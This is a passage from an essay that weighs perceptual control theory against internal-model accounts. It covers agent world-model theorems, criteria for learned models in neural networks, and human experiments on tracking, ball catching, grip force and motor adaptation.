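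People and animals seem much more like an agent that is good at some things and bad at others than like one that fails equally often at everything. For agents with uneven abilities, the theorems imply knowledge of scattered parts of the world, not a complete model of it.

### Is information in a policy a model?

Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that this principle and the good regulator theorem define "internal model" so loosely that the term covers systems that don't use one. This objection applies less to the result of Richens and colleagues. For example, a regulator that always does the same thing would fail half the questions about the door. Still, they say they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model. They haven't shown that the agent uses the model to plan, or that any part of the agent holds it.

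In principle, a robot could pass the door test with a list of answers, one for each value of k (blue, blue, blue, red, red and so on). You could work out the figure of 0.3 from where the answers change, but the robot would contain no signal for it and would never calculate with it.

Researchers who study neural networks have tried to say what more it would take. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, judge a network by its internal activity, and they use a similar case to explain why. A program could predict every position in a game of noughts and crosses by looking up the moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. They require a simple rule, such as a weighted sum, that converts the network's internal activity into a simplified state of the world. In a robot vacuum cleaner, for example,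 this might be its place on a floor plan. They then add three conditions:

- The model is learned if no equally simple rule could read the same thing directly from the network's input.
- It is emergent if no equally simple rule could read it from the output, so that the task didn't force the network to produce it.
- It is causal if changing it changes what the network does in the way one would expect.

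Their standard example is a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units turned out to track whether the reviewer was pleased. The researchers could make the network write favourable or unfavourable text by holding that unit at different values.

By these criteria, the bend in a thermostat's strip is not a learned model, because the temperature is already in the input. This agrees with Kennaway, who called it trivial. But the criteria suit networks better than they suit engineered controllers. A Smith predictor calculates only weighted sums of past readings and references. If its input includes that history, its model wouldn't count as learned either, although it does count as a model by Kennaway's definition. Li and colleagues define a model of how things are and leave the effects of actions for later work, whereas Richens and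 colleagues recover a model of what would happen next.

Neither account fills the gap between information and structure, but the limits of memory give us good reason to expect a capable agent to have both. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth (the exponent itself grows exponentially), so no physical memory could hold a separate answer for each. An agent that handles even a fair sample of them has to work out its answers from something much smaller, and the probabilities themselves are the obvious candidate. This argument, which resembles Wentworth's, makes an internal model likely, but nobody has proved that every compact policy must contain one.

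### Could a hierarchy of controllers do it?

The theorems don't apply to a thermostat or a cruise control, because each pursues one kind of goal, responds to what it senses now, and never has to weigh one course of action against another. They therefore don't contradict Kennaway's claim that some working controllers contain no model. They do bear on a larger idea that his examples encourage, that one could build a whole mind from such controllers.

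A defender of PCT could reply that a hierarchy can pursue more than one goal, because its higher controllers keep changing the references of the lower ones.

But having many references is not enough to meet the conditions of the theorems. If you give the cart a hundred different marks, it drives forwards to those ahead of it and backwards to those behind. From its choices you can learn which way a positive voltage moves it, and little else. Following references in sequence doesn't add much. Archy walked by working through a list of references, and a cart could visit ten marks in order without knowing any probabilities.

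The theorems depend on goals with alternatives, where the agent has to commit to the one more likely to succeed. Powers's hierarchy allows for such choices at the level he called programs. A squirrel that can either jump a gap or go the long way round might perceive the gap's width and jump if it is below some reference. Reorganization or evolution could set that threshold without anything in the squirrel representing its chance of falling. But a different choice, such as two short jumps against one long one, needs another threshold. A hierarchy that chose well across a wide range of such cases would have many thresholds, and an investigator could work out the squirrel's chances from them, as with the robot's buttons. PCT therefore does not avoid the theorem of Richens and colleagues. A hierarchy that met the theorem's conditions would contain the information about those chances, and whether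 its thresholds were a model would be the same kind of question as whether Archy's table is one.

A better reply for PCT is that its references are for perceptions. The goals in the theorems are about the real states of the world, and Cifuentes notes that the result can fail if the goals are about observations instead. If every state looked the same, an agent could satisfy all goals about observations while knowing nothing about the underlying states. The thermostat beside the candle is a mild example, because it responds to the temperature at its sensor rather than the temperature of the room.

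This reply changes what the model has to be about, but it doesn't always remove the need for one. Suppose an animal's perceptions follow one another with fixed probabilities that depend only on its present perception and its action. Then the original theorem applies, with perceptions as the states. An animal that chose well among many long sequences of perceptions would have to contain information about how its actions affect its perceptions, though it wouldn't need information about the things that cause them. Cifuentes leaves open how much an agent must know in the cases between these extremes.

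Kennaway doubted that evolution had built models into the brain, but Richens and colleagues suggest how it might have. If a wrong either-or choice of this kind could kill an animal, the animal would need low regret without practice, so it would already have to contain the information. The suggestion depends on how often animals face such choices and how well they make them, neither of which a theorem can establish.

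## Do people control their actions with or without models?

Kennaway left the question of whether the brain's controllers contain models to experiment. PCT researchers and those who think the brain does contain models have each tended to choose tasks that suit their theory. PCT researchers have mostly used tracking tasks, in which a person moves a handle or joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target. Those who favor models have more often studied reaching, gripping and eye movements, which can end before feedback has time to correct them.

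### Finding the controlled variable

To model a person as a control system, a researcher first has to know what the person is controlling. PCT researchers find out by applying disturbances, in a procedure they call the test for the controlled variable:

1. Guess a variable that the person can perceive and affect, such as the distance between the cursor and the target.
2. Disturb it in a known way, and work out how far it would move if the person did nothing.
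3. Measure how far it really moves. If it moves about as far as expected, the person isn't controlling it, so try another guess.
4. If it moves much less, check that the person's actions are holding it steady and that control fails when the person can no longer perceive it.

According to *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery*, the experimenter also has to work out what information reaches the participant's senses, since nobody can control a variable they can't perceive.

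In 1978 Powers published an experiment in which one handle moved four cursors at once, two of them in the opposite direction to the others. Each cursor also had its own random disturbance, and the participant had to hold one of them still. Powers measured control with a stability factor:

S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

The factor is zero when a cursor moves as much as it would if nobody resisted the disturbance, and −9 when it moves a tenth as much. The chosen cursor scored between −4 and −9, and the other three scored between −1 and 1. The participant's hand moved all four cursors, so the hand movements alone would not have shown which one the participant was controlling.

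The test can also correct a plausible guess about what people are controlling. Marken found in 2014 that people tracked a target less accurately when the cursor was further from it sideways, although the vertical distance they had to close was no greater. A model that controlled the angle between the cursor and the target also became less accurate, but a model that controlled the vertical distance did not.

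Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013), in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, asked 16 students to control a shape, a motion or a sequence in the same animated display. Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, report that the more complex perceptions took longer to control, even though they required the same movement. This fits Powers's claim that higher levels are slower, but almost any theory would predict that people need longer to recognise a sequence than a shape.

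The test identifies what a person controls but not how. Someone who kept the cursor steady by predicting its movements would pass as easily as someone who only reacted to errors.

### Three models and one person

Bourbon and Powers (1993), in *Models and their worlds*, compared three explanations of how a person tracks a target. Their one participant moved a handle to keep a cursor between two marks that travelled up and down a screen. Each run lasted a minute, and a computer recorded the positions 30 times a second.

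The stimulus-response model moved the handle in proportion to the target's position. What Bourbon and Powers called the cognitive model learned the target's movement during practice and replayed it. The third model was a feedback loop:

dh/dt = k(r − p)

where h is the position of the handle and p is the position of the cursor minus that of the target. They fitted k and r to the participant's first run. The best value of k was 8.64 per second, and r was −1 on a screen 200 units high, because the participant tended to keep the cursor slightly below the target.

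In the first run, the target moved at a constant speed. In the second, its speed changed at random. In the third, a hidden disturbance also moved the cursor. The models did not change after the first run, and their predictions were made a few minutes before the participant tried each new condition. The table shows the correlation between each model's handle movements and the participant's.

| Condition | Stimulus-response | Replayed plan | Feedback loop |
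|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.989 |
| Random speeds | 0.989 | 0.230 | 0.981 |
| Random speeds and a hidden disturbance | 0.296 | 0.119 | 0.996 |

The stimulus-response model did about as well as the control loop until the disturbance was introduced. It then failed because it responded only to the target, so it couldn't correct for the disturbance's effect on the cursor. The participant's handle movements had a correlation of −0.992 with the disturbance, although the participant could sense the disturbance only through the cursor.

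Bourbon and Powers argue that any repair to the two losing models would turn them into control systems, because they would have to compare what is happening with what should happen. That is a good argument against the idea that people act by replaying stored commands. But a controller can use both feedback and a model, as the Smith predictor does, and Bourbon and Powers didn't test a controller that uses both. Their experiment shows that the participant used feedback from the cursor, but not whether the participant also used a model.

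In an earlier experiment, Marken and Powers made the simple loop fail by reversing the effect of the handle on the cursor in the middle of a run, like swapping the wires to the cart's motor. There was no jolt to reveal the change. For about 0.4 seconds, the person and the model both drove the cursor further and further from the target. Then the person regained control, but the model didn't. Marken and Powers added a second level that reversed the first level's response whenever it detected the cursor running away, and the new model recovered as the person had. They did well to look for a failure, but they designed the second level after they knew what it had to explain.

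### What a close fit proves

Much of the feedback loop's 0.996 correlation comes from the task, because anyone who follows the target well has to move the handle in nearly the same way. In the third run, the participant's cursor had a correlation of 0.940 with the target. A perfect tracker, whose cursor never left the target, would therefore have matched the participant's cursor at 0.940 without explaining anything about how people track. The feedback loop's cursor matched the participant's at 0.969. Squaring these figures shows that the perfect tracker would leave 12 percent of the variance in the participant's cursor unexplained, while the loop left 6 percent. The loop did capture some of the participant's own errors, but this is a more modest success than 0.996 suggests.

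In *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity* (2017), Parker, Tyson and colleagues ran a similar check. They fitted a loop with four parameters to each of 20 adults, then used it to simulate the same person's tracking later that day and again at least a week later. The average errors were 2.05 and 1.82 percent of the target's range, respectively. Loops fitted to the other 19 people had errors of 2.11 and 1.91 percent. The difference was statistically significant, and each person's parameters were fairly stable over the week, so the loops measure something about individuals. But a loop fitted to someone else did almost as well, so a close fit depends very little on the details of the particular person.

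One critic on LessWrong said that such research overfits, meaning that its models have so many adjustable constants that they would fit almost anything. The criticism is unfair to Bourbon and Powers, whose loop had two constants and predicted results in conditions it had not been fitted to, but it has more merit for other studies. By 2020, 13 published studies had fitted PCT models to tracking, with 53 participants in total. In five of them, the only participant was one of the authors. Most of the 13 tested a model on the same runs used to set its parameters, which makes the fit look better than it is. A systematic review of these studies still found good evidence that people resist disturbances and keep to references of their own, which can differ slightly from what the experimenter asked for. None of the studies had modelled reorganization, the process by which PCT explains learning.

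One participant is enough to show that a person can use feedback to cancel a disturbance that can't be sensed in advance. But to show that people in general use one kind of controller rather than another, researchers need more participants and a comparison of models that make different predictions.

At least one serious rival to Powers's loop contains a model. Joystick movements have a part that follows from the disturbance by a simple linear rule and an irregular part that doesn't. Researchers usually attribute the irregular part to noise in the nerves and muscles. *Visuo‐manual tracking* explains it without such noise, using a controller that works intermittently. Between corrections, the controller relies on its own prediction, and it uses sensory feedback again when the prediction is wrong by more than a set amount. Because it uses feedback, it would also cancel a hidden disturbance.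 Correlations between smooth curves are unlikely to distinguish it from Powers's loop.

### Targets that repeat

Delay provides a better test. What a person sees takes at least a tenth of a second to affect their hand movements, and a feedback loop without a model should lag behind a moving target accordingly. *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control* (Parker, Weightman and colleagues, 2020) reports the lag in 28 people. When the target moved unpredictably, the cursor was 221 milliseconds behind it on average. When the target moved up and down in a smooth, repeating wave, the lag was only 54 milliseconds, which is too short for people to have been reacting to what they had just seen.

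Researchers have usually taken such results to mean that people predict the target with an internal model. Parker and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, in which a person tracks a point slightly ahead of the target:

tracked point = target's position + K × target's velocity

Here both readings are out of date by the delay, and K sets how far ahead the tracked point is. The researchers simulated the participants' movements with this loop and with an ordinary one, trying 60 different delays. For the repeating target, the loop that used velocity fitted the movements better whenever the delay was longer than 170 milliseconds, and it reproduced the short lag at every realistic delay.

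Their reply successfully answers the claim that feedback can't cope with delay, but it is less clear that the loop avoids prediction. The velocity term does the same job as the derivative term in a PID controller, so Kennaway could accept that the loop has no model in his sense. But the loop behaves as if the target will keep its present speed.

If people simply added velocity to position, they should do so for every target, but the velocity loop had no clear advantage when the target was unpredictable. With delays of up to about a quarter of a second, both loops fitted those runs equally well. The participants apparently used the target's velocity only when its movement was regular, so something in them must have distinguished the two kinds of target. Parker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people tracked a repeated stretch of an irregular path better than new stretches, even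 if they hadn't noticed the repetition. Velocity alone can't explain that improvement, because it requires some memory of the path. Parker and colleagues didn't compare their loop with a controller that contained an internal model, and they make no claim about which would perform better.

Miall and Jackson tested in 2006 whether people use something like a Smith predictor, a model engineers invented for controlling systems with delays. They added a delay between the hand and the cursor and let people get used to it. They concluded that the evidence was against the Smith predictor, so a particular model can be wrong about people even in the task it was designed for.

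Eye movements are harder to explain without prediction. One of Kennaway's readers told him in 2009 that human eyes follow moving objects with a neural prediction circuit, not PID control. According to *Sensorimotor control*, a saccade, the quick jump of the eyes from one object to another, ends before visual feedback about it arrives. When the eyes follow a smoothly moving target, they can be ahead of the visual feedback about its position. Monkeys have even kept a moving target's image still on the retina.

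A defender of PCT could explain how the eyes keep up with a target moving at a constant speed by saying that the brain controls a different perception, such as the target's speed through space, which it could get by adding the slip to the speed of the eye. But the internal model principle applies to a target that swings back and forth. If the slip stays at zero, it carries no information about when the eyes should speed up or turn round, so something in the brain has to generate the pattern. In the cart, two linked numbers did this, and they made up a small model by Kennaway's definition.

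The brain also seems to learn the pattern of a target's motion. *Active inference, eye movements and oculomotor delays* notes that the eyes respond to a repeating target with less delay after its first cycle. The paper's basic simulation compensated for delay by extrapolating the target's current motion, but it lagged more after one cycle than at the start. Extrapolation alone would therefore not produce the improvement seen in real eyes.

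### Forces that the arm has learned

In 1994 Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi published the experiment that did most to persuade researchers that the arm's controller contains a model. Participants held the handle of a robot arm and reached for nearby targets while the robot pushed on their hand. The force depended on the direction and speed of the hand's movement and was zero when the hand was still. At first, the force bent the reaches badly, but with practice they became almost as straight as they had been without it. When the experimenters then switched the force off without warning, the hand curved the opposite way.

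Suppose the robot pushes the hand to the right with 10 newtons for each metre per second of forward speed. At 0.4 metres a second the push is 4 newtons, and a trained arm cancels it by pushing 4 newtons to the left. If the robot stops pushing, nothing opposes the arm's push, and the hand veers left. A feedback loop that had not changed during training would not produce this after-effect, because it would have no disturbance to correct. A loop with a higher gain, or an arm that had only stiffened its muscles, would also reach straight once the force was gone. The participants must therefore have learned to push before any error occurred.

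Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi also found after-effects in parts of the workspace where the participants had never felt the force, so the participants could not have just memorised the force at each place. The way the learning spread suggested that the nervous system had learned the force in terms of joints and muscles, not directions in the room.

PCT can explain an after-effect by saying that practice rearranges the connections between controllers. For example, the arm might acquire a new connection that adds a push to the left whenever it moves forwards. That connection would work without forecasting the force, and it would leave an after-effect. But the connection would be like the table in Kennaway's robot Archy, whose arrangement matches the robot's body closely enough to count as a rough model by Kennaway's own definition. The experiment is good evidence that people learn something specific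 about the forces on their arm, but it doesn't show what form that knowledge takes.

Grip provides clearer evidence. If you move a 400-gram cup up and down once a second, 10 centimetres either side of the middle, the load on your fingers varies between about 2.3 and 5.5 newtons. Your grip tightens and loosens in step with the load. If something else jerks the cup, your grip tightens only after roughly a tenth of a second. The nervous system therefore adjusts your grip without waiting to sense the load when your arm's own movement causes it.

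People match their grip to an object's load as they move it, even when similar movements produce different loads. Flanagan and Wing showed this in 1997, in *The role of internal models in motion planning and control*, by having people move objects that resisted them in different ways. A heavy object is hardest to hold when it is speeding up or slowing down, whereas one that resists like a spoon being pulled through honey is hardest to hold when it is moving fastest. Grip force followed the load in both cases, so it peaked at different moments of a similar movement. This is a problem for the obvious PCT reply, which is that one higher-level signal moves the arm and tightens the grip together, so no part of the brain has to forecast the load. A fixed link between arm and fingers would work only if the same movement always produced the same load. The link has to change with the object, in a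 way that reflects how the object's movement produces its load.

In 2003 Flanagan and others gave people an object with unfamiliar dynamics and found that they learned to adjust their grip in anticipation of the load well before they learned to move the object along a straight path. If a single learned rule produced both the grip and the arm's movement, the two should have improved together. The result is easier to explain if the brain can predict what the object will do before it has learned to control it.

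### Changing the rule instead of the model

Most researchers explain this kind of learning with a forward model, a part of the brain that predicts the sensory result of a command. On this view, adaptation, the gradual correction of repeated errors, has two stages. The brain first corrects its forward model, then uses the corrected model to choose better commands. Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021), in *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?*, argue that the second stage may not happen. They accept that the brain has forward models and uses them to keep track of the body. But they suggest that errors may change the policy, the brain's rule for choosing commands, without going through the model.

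The two theories are hard to tell apart in an ordinary experiment. Suppose the cursor always appears 30 degrees to the right of the hand's true direction. A learner with a forward model works out the shift and aims 30 degrees to the left. A learner without one can simply correct its aim after every miss by a tenth of the error, and after 20 reaches it will be aiming 26 degrees to the left. Both learners would show an after-effect when the cursor returned to normal.

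The two kinds of learner behave differently when left and right are reversed on the screen. If the target is straight ahead and the hand goes 2 degrees to the right, the cursor goes 2 degrees to the left. The learner with the simple rule then shifts its aim to the right, which sends the cursor further left. After ten reaches, the error has grown from 2 degrees to more than 5. A learner that planned with an accurate forward model would eventually discover that pushing left sends the cursor right, and would correct the error.

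Hadjiosif and colleagues tested 47 people in three experiments with mirrored feedback. Their unintended learning made the errors larger. This learning developed over time and differed between targets in ways that matched direct changes to the policy, but not planning with a forward model. Another experiment isolated unintended learning, which again went in the wrong direction under a mirror, as though the screen had been rotated.

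This result means that after-effects don't prove the brain plans with a model. It also supports Kennaway's general view, because a controller that adjusts its own rule by a fixed fraction of the error contains no description of the arm or the screen. But the evidence comes from an extreme kind of feedback and concerns only the part of learning that people don't intend. People can learn to use a mirror, so they must also have another way of learning.

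In *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control*, Yang, Cowan and Haith (2021) studied how people learn a tracking task too fast for deliberate strategies. Some participants tracked with rotated feedback and others with mirrored feedback. The results showed that people both adjusted the controller they already had and built a new one for the task, to different degrees in the two conditions. Marken and Powers's participant, who regained control within half a second of a reversal, probably had something like a second controller ready from long practice.

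### Running to catch a ball

The two accounts are most evenly matched in explaining how people catch a high ball, because each gives a complete explanation. A fielder might predict where the ball will land, run there and wait. Or the fielder might run so as to keep some feature of the ball's appearance under control, and arrive at the right place without working out where that was.

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman found a suitable feature. Let α be the angle between the ground and the fielder's line of sight to the ball. Then tan α is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. Suppose the batter hits a ball straight towards the fielder at 20 metres a second upwards and 15 metres a second forwards. If we ignore air resistance and take gravity as 10 metres per second squared, the ball lands 60 metres from the batter after four seconds. The table shows tan α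 for fielders who stand still at three distances from the batter.

| Time (seconds) | Fielder at 50 m | Fielder at 60 m | Fielder at 70 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

If the fielder is standing where the ball will land, the tangent rises at a steady rate. If the rise speeds up, the ball will go overhead, so the fielder should run backwards. If the rise slows down, the ball will drop in front, so the fielder should run forwards.

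A fielder who keeps the rate perfectly constant will reach the ball. When the ball lands, its height is zero, but the tangent has been rising throughout the flight and is above zero. The tangent is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder, so this is possible only if that distance is also zero. The argument doesn't depend on gravity, wind or air resistance, so the fielder doesn't need to know about them. In the example, a fielder who starts at 50 metres and keeps the rate constant will move back at a steady 2.5 metres a second and reach 60 metres just as the ball does.

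In the 1990s, Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed fielders catching balls. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rising at a nearly constant rate, and they were often still moving when they made the catch. A fielder who had predicted the landing point could have run there at once and waited, but they didn't usually do this.

Marken turned the idea into a working PCT model in 2005. According to Mansell and Carey, the model controls two perceptions, the speed of the ball's image on the retina and the image's sideways distance from a central point. It gets to the ball without using physics or predicting the ball's path.

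But filmed catches can't distinguish the theories, because they all predict that a good fielder will follow a similar path to a normal ball. Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, therefore had experienced ball players chase simulated balls whose vertical motion changed in mid-air. The players changed how they ran, as they would if they were cancelling any acceleration in the tangent. If they had predicted the landing point from the early part of the flight, they should have kept running towards that point. The results also contradicted a rival feedback theory, in which fielders keep the ball's image moving along a straight line. This is strong evidence that fielders control the tangent, though it is harder to rule out that they keep making new predictions throughout the flight.

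Kennaway used the same example in 2009 but described a different strategy, in which a fielder can catch the ball by keeping its direction constant both sideways and in elevation. His geometry is right, since anything that stays in the same direction while getting closer is on a collision course. Fielders do seem to keep the sideways direction roughly constant, but they let the elevation rise. To hold it at 45 degrees in the example above, the fielder would have to be 30 metres from the batter after one second and 50 metres after two, which means running at 20 metres a second. Kennaway was right that fielders use feedback but wrong about which variable they control vertically, and PCT researchers test their guesses to catch such mistakes.

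*Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) suggests that the two accounts are less opposed than they seem. Belousov and colleagues modelled the fielder as an ideal planner who is uncertain about the ball, sees it imperfectly and takes time to react, then computed the best policy under various conditions. When the fielder had enough time to keep watching the ball, the best policy reproduced the four main catching rules in the literature, including a steadily rising tangent. When reactions were slow compared with the ball's flight, or the view of the ball was poor, the best policy was to predict the landing point and run to it.

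They found this by numerical optimisation, so it shows only that the rules were best in the conditions they tried. The result resembles the case of the jolted cart, where an ideal Bayesian reasoner and a device that multiplied one number by −0.5 made identical moves. A fielder who follows the simple rule may, without planning, be doing exactly what a planner would recommend.

Other ways of intercepting a ball do seem to require prediction. In *Saccades to future ball location reveal memory-based prediction* (Diaz, Cooper and colleagues, 2013), people hit a bouncing ball in virtual reality. Before the ball bounced, their eyes jumped to a place it would pass through afterwards. When the experimenters changed how bouncy the ball was, people learned to look in the new place. They couldn't see how bouncy the ball was before it bounced, so they must have used what they had learned from earlier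 bounces. By Kennaway's standard, this knowledge is much more like a model than anything a fielder needs to catch a high ball.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent work makes it more plausible that people learn by changing their control policy directly, but it doesn't rule out prediction. *A neural implementation model of feedback-based motor learning* (2025) describes a simulated neural network that corrects its movements using feedback and uses the same correction signal to change its own connections. Over repeated reaches, the network learned to compensate for a lasting disturbance before any error appeared, and its internal activity changed in ways similar to neural activity in monkeys' motor cortex. It had no separate forward model to plan with. Feedback corrections can therefore teach a controller to act in advance, although a simulation can't prove that brains learn this way.

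In *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation*, Szarka, Kim and colleagues (2025) had participants "reach" for a target by pushing on a handle that stayed still, while a cursor moved off at an angle to the target. The participants were supposed to ignore the cursor, but their pushes gradually adapted to it. They couldn't have been comparing the cursor with a felt movement of the hand, because the hand hadn't moved. Szarka and colleagues take this as evidence that the brain predicts the result of a push from the command that produced it. But a learner could also adapt by comparing the cursor with the target, which requires no prediction, so the result fits forward models without ruling out this alternative.

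In *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) found that the unintended part of learning involves more than one process. In their first experiment, the cursor appeared 1.5 seconds after each reach, a delay long enough to prevent the best-known kind of unintended learning, which they call recalibration. They rotated the cursor by half a degree more on each reach, up to 70 degrees. They then told the 19 participants to stop compensating and reach straight for the target, but the participants were still off by 10 to 14 degrees.

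In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues warned one group about the rotation and told another only that people's reaches tend to drift when they can't see their hands. Both groups practised with the same rotation, but the after-effect was much larger in the group told about drift. Wang and colleagues conclude that people attribute part of the error to their own bodies, and keep correcting for that part after they stop correcting for the screen. They call this implicit aiming.

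The two processes also differed in a second round of training, when implicit aiming was faster and recalibration was slower. Wang and colleagues reproduced the aiming results with a model that identifies the current situation and retrieves what it learned there. They reproduced recalibration with a model of the cerebellum in which groups of cells push the aim in opposite directions and nothing represents the situation. The cerebellar model failed on the aiming data, but they couldn't run the other model on the recalibration data, so the comparison is incomplete. Like most researchers, they assumed that recalibration depends on errors in a sensory prediction, and they didn't test the alternative that it changes the policy directly.

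Even so, their results make it unlikely that one answer covers all human action. A person learning a single task seems to use both a process that infers the cause of an error and one that corrects errors automatically, even when the correction is unhelpful.

The evidence that people use models comes mainly from tasks where feedback arrives too late to guide the action. A person tracking an unpredictable target can only respond to what has just happened, and a feedback loop with no model explains the movements about as well as any alternative. It does equally well for a fielder who can watch a high ball all the way down. But a lifted object can slip before the fingers react to its weight, and a bouncing ball can pass before the eyes catch up with it. The best explanation for how people handle those tasks is that they have learned how the object behaves and act in advance. Researchers still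 dispute whether people use a model when reaching against a force they have learned to counter, because a changed control rule and a changed model would both leave the same after-effect.

Kennaway wrote in 2009 that he saw no need to suppose that brains work by models. The experiments on tracking and on high balls support this view. The grip experiments are the hardest for it to explain, because people adjust their grip to several kinds of load within a similar movement and learn to anticipate a new load before they can control it. To explain that without a model, PCT would need a working simulation that starts with an unfamiliar object and, as people do, learns the grip before it learns to control the object.
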